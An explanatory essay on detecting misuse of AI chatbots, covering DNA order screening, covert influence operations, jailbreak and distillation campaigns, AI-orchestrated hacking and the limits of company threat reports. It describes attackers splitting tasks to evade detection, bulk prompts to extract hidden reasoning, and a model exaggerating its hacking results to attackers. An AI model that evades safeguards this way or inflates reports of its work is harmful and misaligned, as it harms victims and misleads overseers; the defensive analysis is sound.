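Some scientists think discussions of chatbots neglect how much a weapon requires besides information. Producing a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated practice. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai who used to work in a Defense Department laboratory, compared viruses to complex machines in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. If the physical steps are the main obstacle, governments might do more good by guarding those steps than by asking companies to read more conversations.

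The most developed proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which laboratories buy from specialised suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and ask who the customer is before shipping. Many suppliers already do this voluntarily. AI industry leaders have signed a letter urging the US Congress to make screening mandatory, according to CybersecAsia.

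Screening orders for genetic material has a large statistical advantage over reading chats, because millions of people ask about diseases and poisons out of curiosity, but very few order genetic material from a dangerous pathogen. Those who do should be able to name a laboratory. A false alarm means some paperwork and a delay for a legitimate customer. Screening would also cover people who, as Pearl notes, can remove the refusals from openly available models and run them on their own machines.

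Screening is not a complete defence. A study in *Science* found that AI tools could generate thousands of altered sequences for dangerous agents that some screening systems failed to recognise, though the researchers also proposed improvements, Ynetnews reports. SecureBio now tests whether models can help people get past screening. A version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals produced the first response to earn full marks on that test. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability, and left open whether it would work in practice. Suppliers therefore have to keep updating their checks, much as developers do with their classifiers.

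DNA screening would also have done little about most of the requests in the *Journal*'s report, because they concerned poisons, and a poisoner usually doesn't need to order DNA. Governments restrict the sale of some toxic chemicals, but they can't restrict everything that could kill one person. The user who threatened their parents mainly endangered two people, whom the police could have found and warned. Human review is most valuable in cases like that, where the threat is personal and someone can check it.

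The case for putting controls on materials first is much stronger for a weapon that could start an epidemic. One missed conversation could be disastrous, and the reviewer may be unable to judge either the science or the user. A supplier who receives a suspicious order at least knows the customer's name and delivery address, and has a reason to delay the order. A refused order and a flagged chatbot conversation from the same person would be far more worrying together than either alone. Combining this evidence would require companies to share people's names, though most of those people would have done nothing wrong, so there would need to be strict limits on who may request the information and when.

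## Finding covert influence operations

Unlike a recipe for a poison, a social media post usually isn't dangerous as soon as a user has it. Someone running an influence operation might ask ChatGPT for seven short posts criticising a government's foreign policy, but so might a campaign volunteer, a student or an advertising agency. The posts become part of an operation only when seven accounts publish them under false names, which happens outside the chatbot.

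Knowing the subject of a request doesn't help much either in identifying an influence operation. In 2026 OpenAI found users, probably in China, who asked for comments and comic strips about rising electricity prices in the United States, based on reporting by a genuine regional newspaper. Many Americans have the same complaint, so a classifier trained on those requests would mostly flag sincere ones.

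Investigators therefore look at who is asking, what else that person uses the chatbot for, and where the text turns up afterwards.

### Signs that connect accounts to a campaign

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, contains examples of most of the signs that investigators use. One is a mismatch between the language of the prompts and the language of the posts. In a campaign OpenAI nicknamed Trolling Stone, users who mainly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian asked it for comments in Argentinian Spanish defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina.

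Language can also contradict a cover story. Another group drafted emails for a consulting firm supposedly based in Hong Kong, but prompted in the simplified characters of mainland China instead of the traditional ones common in Hong Kong. Its accounts were mostly active during mainland business hours. (This group was approaching American officials and policy analysts, possibly to recruit them, but working hours can give away an influence operation in the same way.)

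Accounts may also divide the work between them. In the Trolling Stone operation, some accounts produced articles about Rudnev and others wrote the reader comments underneath. A user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day, a request that is unlikely to have an innocent purpose.

The published text is often the most useful sign of a covert influence operation. In an operation called Fish Food, linked to the Russian media network Rybar, one prompt produced seven tweets. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

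Most of these signs are weak evidence on their own. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so propagandists and students there both need a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) to use it. A Russian-speaking shopkeeper in London may well ask in Russian for posts in English. Suppose 10 million ordinary accounts and 1,000 accounts run by influence operations ask a chatbot for social media posts. If half of the operation accounts and 1% of the ordinary ones prompt in one language for posts in another, that sign picks out 500 operation accounts and 100,000 ordinary ones. Now suppose several seemingly unrelated social media accounts have published identical text that the chatbot wrote for 300 of those operation accounts and 10 of those ordinary ones. About 97% of the chatbot accounts with both signs belong to operations.

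The numbers are invented, but they show why investigators value matching posts so highly. Finding matches takes a lot of work, because a person or a program has to search social media for text from 100,500 accounts. An investigator who starts with a suspicious post or a tip can skip most of that work.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates many of the operations it finds by how far they spread. Ben Nimmo devised the rating system in *The Breakout Scale*, published in 2020 by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. He later became an investigator at OpenAI. The table gives the six categories and the ratings of the operations discussed here.

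| Category | How far the operation spreads | OpenAI's ratings in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One community on one platform | Tech and Tariffs |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Bogus Bylines (comments) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (lower end), Fish Food (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Trolling Stone and No Bell (both low end), Bogus Bylines (articles) |
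| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent figures | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or a call to violence | None |

None of the influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them, in May 2024, scored above 2, according to The Record. Nimmo said at the time that AI made posts easier to produce and translate but did not solve the harder problem of getting people to see them. Michigan Public (2024) quotes him warning against complacency because operations that have failed for years can suddenly break out.

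The tweets from Fish Food support his point about distribution. The most popular of the six had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same prompt produced both, so the quality of the AI's writing can hardly explain the difference.

Analysts can use the scale to rate an operation without measuring whether it changed anyone's behaviour, as Brookings explains. This makes the scale practical, because outsiders can see reposts and news stories but not changes of mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. By that standard, none of the ratings in the table measures influence. But measuring it that way would require a similar audience that never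 saw the posts, which is difficult to find afterwards.

A more practical objection is that some operations aren't meant to reach a large audience. A campaign to frighten one dissident into silence, for example, could achieve its goal and still score 1 on the scale. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds the scale suitable for operations that try to go viral but limited for others.

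### Status reports from Chinese law enforcement

Harassment of this kind was a large part of the Chinese case from February 2026, in which ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user submitted a six-part plan in mid-October 2025, before Takaichi became prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. OpenAI banned a single account and did not explain what first drew its attention to it.

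At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. It covered five of the six parts of the plan, so the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report also listed hashtags the operation had launched, including one that means "right-wing symbiont". The phrase is rare enough to search for, and investigators found it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artwork, in posts that began in late October. In November, accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version, and one YouTube channel used both versions under copies of the same video.

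The user exposed the campaign by using ChatGPT for secretarial work. The posts themselves did not appear to come from ChatGPT, so a search for its output on social media would not have found them.

Other status reports described earlier campaigns. One described how operators had spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America had reported on such a hoax in 2023. Another described a website that published dissidents' personal details under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". In 2024, OpenAI had linked a site with that name to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. These matches confirm that the campaigns took place. They are weaker evidence that the user's colleagues ran them, since an official who wanted to impress a superior could have read about them. The hashtag is stronger evidence because the user reported it at about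 the time it first appeared.

OpenAI could not check everything the user claimed. The user said that operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident and had forged documents from a US county court, but these acts might not have left any public trace.

The campaign against Takaichi reached very few people. By late November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The unit's wider work also drew little engagement by the user's own figures. Fewer than 150 of its more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI did not give the case a Breakout rating. A low rating would fit the memes but not the harassment, because the user also claimed that dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. But at least three of the named targets were still active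 on X at the end of November.

### Comments on American data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. The first, which OpenAI calls Data Center Bandwagon, produced the comments about electricity prices. Its users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private technology company whose clients included provincial governments.

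Again, the users revealed what they were doing by using ChatGPT for office work. They uploaded a report on their strategy and had ChatGPT edit others, which discussed how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and keep backup accounts in case the platform removed some. Someone who was only worried about the electricity bill would have no use for such reports. The reports helped investigators interpret the comments as part of a campaign, and the investigators found matching text and images on X.

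The second group, Tech and Tariffs, asked for cartoons that attacked American trade policy and specified that they show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the group's social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people or accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments. The vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not determine which institution the users worked for.

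Investigators also connected this group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. Those posts did not seem to have been written with ChatGPT, so investigators could not match them to its output. But the accounts reposted the group's material, and both sets of accounts once quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it looked fake and dated from late 2025. This is decent evidence of coordination, though weaker than identical text, and OpenAI called the link only "likely".

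OpenAI put this activity in Category 1. Most posts drew little or no response, and X had already suspended the accounts that quoted the tweet. OpenAI had an interest here, since it needs data centres and the false claims were about its own product, but it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns. That acknowledgement matters because a company could easily use the discovery of such an operation to dismiss genuine opponents as foreign agents.

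### The Burke Institute's borrowed experts

The inquiry into the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank in Israel, started with social media posts. The ChatGPT users behind the posts wrote in Russian and told the chatbot to hide any sign of Russian in their English comments. One user also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, France, Poland, Turkey and the United States, and kept asking for Russian summaries of the channels' activity.

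OpenAI found stronger evidence on the institute's website, which ChatGPT had not written. Investigators checked 36 articles and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere. It had listed an Australian food scientist as the author of one about migration. Another article called a former German government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so somebody had probably run a Russian text through translation software.

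Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, checked the institute independently. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whom the website listed as an expert, denied any association with the institute. Two other listed experts had died before it was founded. The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank and was not responsible for who cited its work. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

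Individual posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, so OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

### False fronts in Latin America and the press

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that hid behind seemingly independent researchers and journalists. The Russian one, Dark Clark, used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use ChatGPT to create campaign material. A classifier looking for propaganda would therefore have had little to detect.

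The reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on relations between India and Latin America. Its operators ran it through an invented person, Mia Clark, who hired real researchers in the region and paid their salaries. OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The researchers apparently did not know who employed them, so even an expert who read the articles closely might have found nothing wrong with them.

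The operators also claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Lima from a fake education authority's address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found outside support for part of this claim. A Peruvian news outlet had covered one such event, and after a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entry.

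That reaction helped make Dark Clark the first operation OpenAI has put in Category 5. The rating is defensible because the story traveled from a school in Lima to a European politician. But a politician who already disliked Bandera's admirers might have criticized them anyway, and the rating can't show whether the story changed any minds in Peru, Poland or Brussels. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that other fakes from the operation spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

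Dark Clark's operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so investigators had to treat their reports with suspicion. This habit also makes it harder to tell who the operators were. They claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already attributed that story to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. The claim could mean that Dark Clark belongs to Politology, or that its operators were again taking credit for someone else's work. OpenAI did not say which was true.

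The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists. Its users prompted ChatGPT mainly in Persian. They had it polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NBC News, which NPR cites, counted at least 21 in the Middle East Monitor, a British site. Other articles appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without an editor's approval, so not every placement means the operators fooled a journalist. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operators' social media comments, which drew little response, Category 2.

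Neither NPR nor Antoniuk reports what first drew OpenAI's attention to the two groups. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians' attempt to save work with AI "helped get them caught".

### Leads from other companies

Operators often use several services, and each company sees only part of what they do. OpenAI began investigating an operation it calls No Bell after a lead from Meta, which could see the operation's Facebook pages. The person behind it used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics and also asked it for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen in Norway. Investigators found no trace of him in the university's library, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. By combining the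 Facebook pages with the ChatGPT drafts, the two companies could show that one person was supplying several supposed African news outlets.

A published report can serve as a lead for another company. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted an influence operation and described it publicly. OpenAI used that description to link the operation to the actor behind A2Z, a campaign OpenAI had stopped the year before. The actor had moved from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, which neither company could have seen from its own conversations alone.

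Anthropic can also look for operations with the software that summarises its users' conversations, which could reveal a network before it has published anything. The Burke inquiry, by contrast, could not have started until the posts were public. But the software has to process the conversations of a great many people who have done nothing suspicious, whereas an investigator who starts from a public post can go more directly to the accounts behind it.

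### What investigators added, and how late the bans came

Human readers may not have discovered all of these operations. A language model could probably flag something as obvious as a status report about fake accounts and harassed dissidents. OpenAI has not disclosed whether software or a person first detected the accounts in the two Chinese cases.

The investigators' contribution is clearer in the next steps, when they picked a rare hashtag out of a long report and searched for it, recognised a Russian word in an English article, and doubted operators who were boasting to their bosses. A classifier that scores conversations does none of this, but AI agents with web access could now do much of the searching and perhaps question some of the operators' claims. A person should still check the result, because naming a think tank or a government as part of a covert operation is a serious accusation.

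In all four cases, material had spread before OpenAI announced its bans. The first of the Iranian articles that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, the month of the announcement. The Burke Institute's website had carried articles since about October 2025, some ten months before OpenAI exposed it. ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi before the posts appeared, but the operators went ahead with other tools. According to the user's status report, social media platforms then removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

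Some of this delay comes with the method, because investigators who rely on matching posts will nearly always find an operation only after it has posted something. They may still find it before many people have seen the posts. *Cheap Tricks*, by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found that some AI-assisted operations rely on large amounts of poor material that hardly anyone engages with. An early ban can keep such an operation small. The delay matters more for operations like Bogus Bylines, whose articles reached established outlets. Bot Mutiny counts 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

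A ban may not end an operation. OpenAI (2025) found that an operation it had reported the year before was active again, with more short videos. Publicity may do more lasting damage than a ban. The Middle East Monitor has taken down its pages for the invented journalists, and those names will be of little use to the operators now. The operators can open a new ChatGPT account in minutes, but they took more than a year to give the seven invented journalists a record of published work.

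## Finding jailbreak campaigns and organised hacking

In a jailbreak campaign, one actor or an organised group repeatedly tries to talk a chatbot out of its refusals, learns which attempts work and reuses them. Many other people try only once or twice, mostly out of curiosity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes an AI laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make the model reveal reasoning that Anthropic keeps hidden. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the successful methods in a larger operation.

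A reviewer who opened one of those requests would have seen a strange prompt, much like one from a curious user. Organised hackers can be just as hard to recognise from one conversation, because they may ask for help with small technical jobs that a company's own security staff also do. The main signs of a campaign are the number of similar requests and the connections between the accounts that send them.

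### Connecting accounts through technical data

The best-documented examples come from model copying by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but some also do it covertly with a competitor's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

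The prompts looked harmless too. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A reviewer would rightly dismiss that prompt on its own, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

Anthropic noticed that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. To find out who was responsible, it compared IP addresses and the technical data attached to each request. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had coordinated traffic timing. Investigators used the request data to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek, and found that it matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, they checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had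 seen the same actors on their own services.

Software can easily group accounts that share a payment card, but deciding that a group belongs to a particular laboratory takes more judgement. Anthropic's claims have some outside support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Anthropic did not report when the three campaigns began or how long they ran before the bans. It found MiniMax's campaign while that campaign was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

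Technical signals can also implicate innocent people. Everyone at a university may share a few IP addresses. One network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers, some of whom may have thought they were buying cheap access to it. Like the signs of an influence operation, a shared address is weak evidence without other signs, such as a shared card or nearly identical prompts.

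Bans alone did not stop the copying. In its September report, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over nine times the total it had reported for the other three laboratories in February. At its peak, the operation produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The higher total may partly reflect better detection, but it gives little reason to think the February disclosure deterred anyone.

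### Extortion and espionage

Hacking campaigns usually involve fewer accounts, and they harm people outside the AI company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude to help break into networks, sort the stolen files and work out how much each victim could pay. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

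Investigators found this attacker by looking for suspicious activity, which Anthropic calls ad hoc threat hunting. They banned the accounts, passed technical details to partners and began work on a classifier for this kind of attack. Anthropic later said it discovered the attacker in June 2025. It has not published the date of the first misuse, so the month in which the 17 organisations were affected does not show how long the attacker went unnoticed.

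Threat hunting also uncovered a nine-month Chinese campaign against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. Its length shows the risk of relying on investigators to think of the right place to look.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

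The attackers passed their work off as legitimate and used software to split it into separate tasks, each of which looked acceptable on its own. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators spent ten days establishing the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic did not disclose when the attackers had started, so the time from first misuse to first ban is unknown.

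Investigators also had to work out which break-ins were real. Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for example by claiming it had obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator who believed these claims could have warned organisations that had not been broken into, or overestimated what the attackers had stolen.

### When the account holder is a victim

Many businesses use Claude through an API key, a secret code that lets their software send requests charged to their account. Criminals steal these keys and use them to run attacks. The key's owner pays for the attacker's requests, which are mixed in with the owner's legitimate ones.

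Anthropic's September report includes several such cases. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political hacker, apparently working alone, used stolen keys for a month to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with companies that supplied them with software. The hacker got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to either case.

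Account history can mislead a reviewer when an attacker is using a stolen key. The account may belong to a respectable company with years of ordinary use, so a few strange requests can look like the work of its own security team. Banning the account would stop the attacker but also punish the company. Blocking the key and telling the owner to replace it makes more sense, but someone must first recognise that two different people are using the account.

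In a similar case in July 2024, Microsoft noticed that somebody was using Azure customers' keys to make prohibited images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the people responsible had stolen the keys and built software that gave others access to OpenAI's image generator. Users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft usually emails the customer when its reviewers confirm a pattern of abuse. These customers were victims of theft, so such an email could warn them.

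Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court unsealed the case in January, as The Record reported. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members then began to blame one another, and some appear to have emailed the company's lawyers information about the others. Members also published the lawyers' personal details.

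By late February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries. The lawsuit let Microsoft do things that reviewers can't, such as seize a website and use legal procedures to identify anonymous people. But seven months after the discovery of the stolen keys, Microsoft's allegations were still unproven.

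### Attacks that take hours

Investigations that take days are slow compared with attacks by AI agents. In one ShinyHunters case, an attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A different group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It was partly trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never did.

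An attack can take very little of a human operator's time. In one sequence from the espionage campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. The campaign no longer looks exceptional, because Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) finds that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents.

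The harm from a delay depends on the attacker's pace. The 2025 extortionist reached 17 organisations in a month. At that rate, if a company took ten days to stop an attacker, there would be five or six more victims. The group that targeted 30 AI companies in four days would have finished before a ten-day investigation was half over.

As with instructions for a weapon, a ban can't take back code that a model has already written. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes malware that Claude wrote for a Russian-speaking developer, which turned up within two hours on VirusTotal, a website where people check suspicious files.

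Only automated defences can reliably act fast enough to interrupt attacks like these. But security professionals test networks for weaknesses with their owners' permission, and many of their requests resemble an attacker's. Software that immediately suspends every suspicious account will sometimes cut off a company that is trying to fix a weakness or respond to a break-in. As a compromise, software could pause the riskiest activity and an on-call investigator could check it within an hour. The chatbot provider would need staff at night and at weekends, and could afford this only if its software raised few false alarms.

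Comparing hours with days exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a break-in is only part of a criminal operation. People still choose the targets, review what the agents have stolen and try to profit from it. The 2025 extortionist gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. A company that hears from investigators on the second day has already lost its data, but it can still shut the attacker out, call the police and decide how to respond to the demand.

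### What a slow investigation can still achieve

Warning victims can be valuable even after the AI company has banned the attacker, because a ban doesn't remove the attacker's access to victims' systems. In the espionage campaign, there was evidence that the operators had handed their access to other teams for longer use. The French-speaking hacker had tampered with at least one victim's backups, so restoring from them would have let the hacker back in. Someone who had read the conversations could warn the victim before it used the backups.

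Investigations also give automated defences specific signs to look for. In October 2024 a North Korean group opened four accounts with Anthropic, using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had linked to earlier attacks. Those findings allowed software to ban two of the accounts immediately, before the group had sent a prompt. The group abandoned the other two.

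It is harder to show that Anthropic's own investigations have had the same effect. After the extortion case, Anthropic built new detection for that kind of hacking, and three months after discovering that attacker it detected the espionage campaign from the campaign's activity. This is consistent with better detection, but the two attackers behaved differently and Anthropic did not credit the new tools. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. Automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts between them. Knowing how many each had found first, and how soon, would show much more clearly what investigators add.

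Stronger defences may also send attackers elsewhere. The Chinese developer Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company, because they thought the protections were weaker. Leads from other companies helped to expose some of the influence operations and could help here too.

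Even after a ban, the attacker may come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic had learned of the platform when a classifier blocked a request about making a virus more dangerous. The platform had sent requests through a service with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store conversations, so investigators had less to read afterwards. They followed the connections, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told other AI companies and the authorities, but the operators were using Claude again within days.

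## What developers' threat reports can and cannot prove

Most public knowledge of these campaigns comes from the companies that stopped them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish threat reports on selected cases. These reports are good evidence that certain people misused a chatbot and that the company eventually noticed, but they show little about how well detection works. They rarely give the number of flags reviewers read, the number of cases reviewers wrongly dismissed or the time from the first misuse to the ban, and they can't include operations that nobody found.

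### Ten published successes

OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 contains ten cases, but it cannot establish what share of such operations on ChatGPT OpenAI caught. Ten cases would be 91% of the total if there were eleven operations at the time, but only 1% if there were a thousand.

Either rate would cover only ChatGPT, and Parameter quotes Michael Flossman, head of OpenAI's threat intelligence division, as saying that adversaries "routinely jump between models".

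The published cases aren't a representative sample of the ones a company finds. Anthropic picked the "most notable and novel" activity for its September 2026 report and warned that it was not typical misuse. The cases a company finds are also skewed. People who paste their work reports into a chatbot are easier to find than people who only ask for an occasional translation, so the operators in threat reports may be more careless than operators in general.

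Changes in reported misuse from one period to the next can reflect better detection as well as changes in attackers' behavior. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse and chosen for analysis. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. The researchers think attackers are doing riskier things with AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

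Better detection could explain the whole rise in the share of higher-risk accounts. Suppose there were 100 low-risk and 100 higher-risk attackers in each half-year. If Anthropic caught 60 low-risk and 30 higher-risk attackers in the first half, 33% of the accounts in its data would be higher-risk. If it caught 60 low-risk and 76 higher-risk attackers in the second half, the share would be 56%, even though the attackers had not changed. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse. An account that software closed after one request would leave little detail, so the data probably over-represent attackers who lasted longer.

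Google's finding that attackers are moving to autonomous agents needs similar caution, since Google can only count the attackers it has noticed.

### How the cases began

A threat report would be more useful for judging human review if it recorded what first led the company to each case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, but does not give the number of cases from each. The table covers 18 cases that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026.

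| Case | Number | Company and year | What began it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data extortion; Chinese campaign in Vietnam | 2 | Anthropic, 2025 | Investigators' own search |
| Chinese espionage against about 30 targets | 1 | Anthropic, 2025 | The attackers' sustained activity; no word on who or what noticed |
| No Bell | 1 | OpenAI, 2026 | Lead from Meta |
| Two scams run from Cambodia | 2 | OpenAI, 2026 | No explanation |
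| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | 1 | OpenAI, 2026 | No explanation |
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs | 2 | OpenAI, 2026 | No explanation |
| Burke Institute | 1 | OpenAI, 2026 | AI-generated social media posts; no word on who or what noticed |
| Hacking cases in the September report | 6 | Anthropic, 2026 | No explanation |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | 1 | Anthropic, 2026 | Tip from outside investigators |
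| Covert access to Claude for scientists | 1 | Anthropic, 2026 | Classifier blocked a request |

The companies clearly explain how they found five of the 18 cases, partly explain two and don't explain the other eleven. None of the five began with a reviewer reading a flagged conversation and recognising an operation. Some of the others may have begun that way, but these reports don't prove that reading flagged conversations uncovers organised misuse.

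The Central African case shows why it matters where a lead comes from. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about the network, which included a Russian-speaking user in Bangui who was producing material for a radio station's daily broadcasts. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour. That was a good response, but Anthropic's own systems had not identified the network.

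One of the Cambodian scams used fake law firms to steal from people who had already lost money to fraud. The FBI warned the public about it in August 2025, six months before OpenAI published the case. OpenAI may have banned the scammers before the warning or gone looking for them because of it. It gave no date for the bans, so readers can't tell whether it detected the scam independently.

### Attribution and hedged wording

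A company's evidence gets weaker the further its claims go beyond its own records. OpenAI can be nearly certain that ChatGPT wrote a particular post, because it has the original text, but it has to infer who typed the prompt, who employed that person and who paid the employer.

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, partly through their shared hosting, but could not confirm which customers had ordered the articles. It also described a group of Chinese-speaking hackers as running an espionage operation, although two of them were undergraduates and the group focused its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China. Those facts leave open whether the group had a government sponsor.

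In its June 2026 report, OpenAI used "likely" more than a dozen times, for several kinds of claim. It said the ChatGPT users in the Tech and Tariffs case were likely in China and likely supported activities that served the Communist Party's interests. It also said that the accounts that posted their work on X were likely fake, and that the accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI likely belonged to the same network.

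American intelligence agencies use "likely" for probabilities between 55% and 80%. If OpenAI used the word the same way and the four claims were independent, the chance that all four are true would be between 9% and 41%. The real chance is probably higher, because each claim makes the others more plausible. Even so, a news story that reports all four as facts omits considerable uncertainty.

The level of certainty can also vary within a single report. OpenAI first described a romance scam from Cambodia as likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but later in the report it assessed that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time. It based that estimate on the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify, and many of the targets may never have paid anything.

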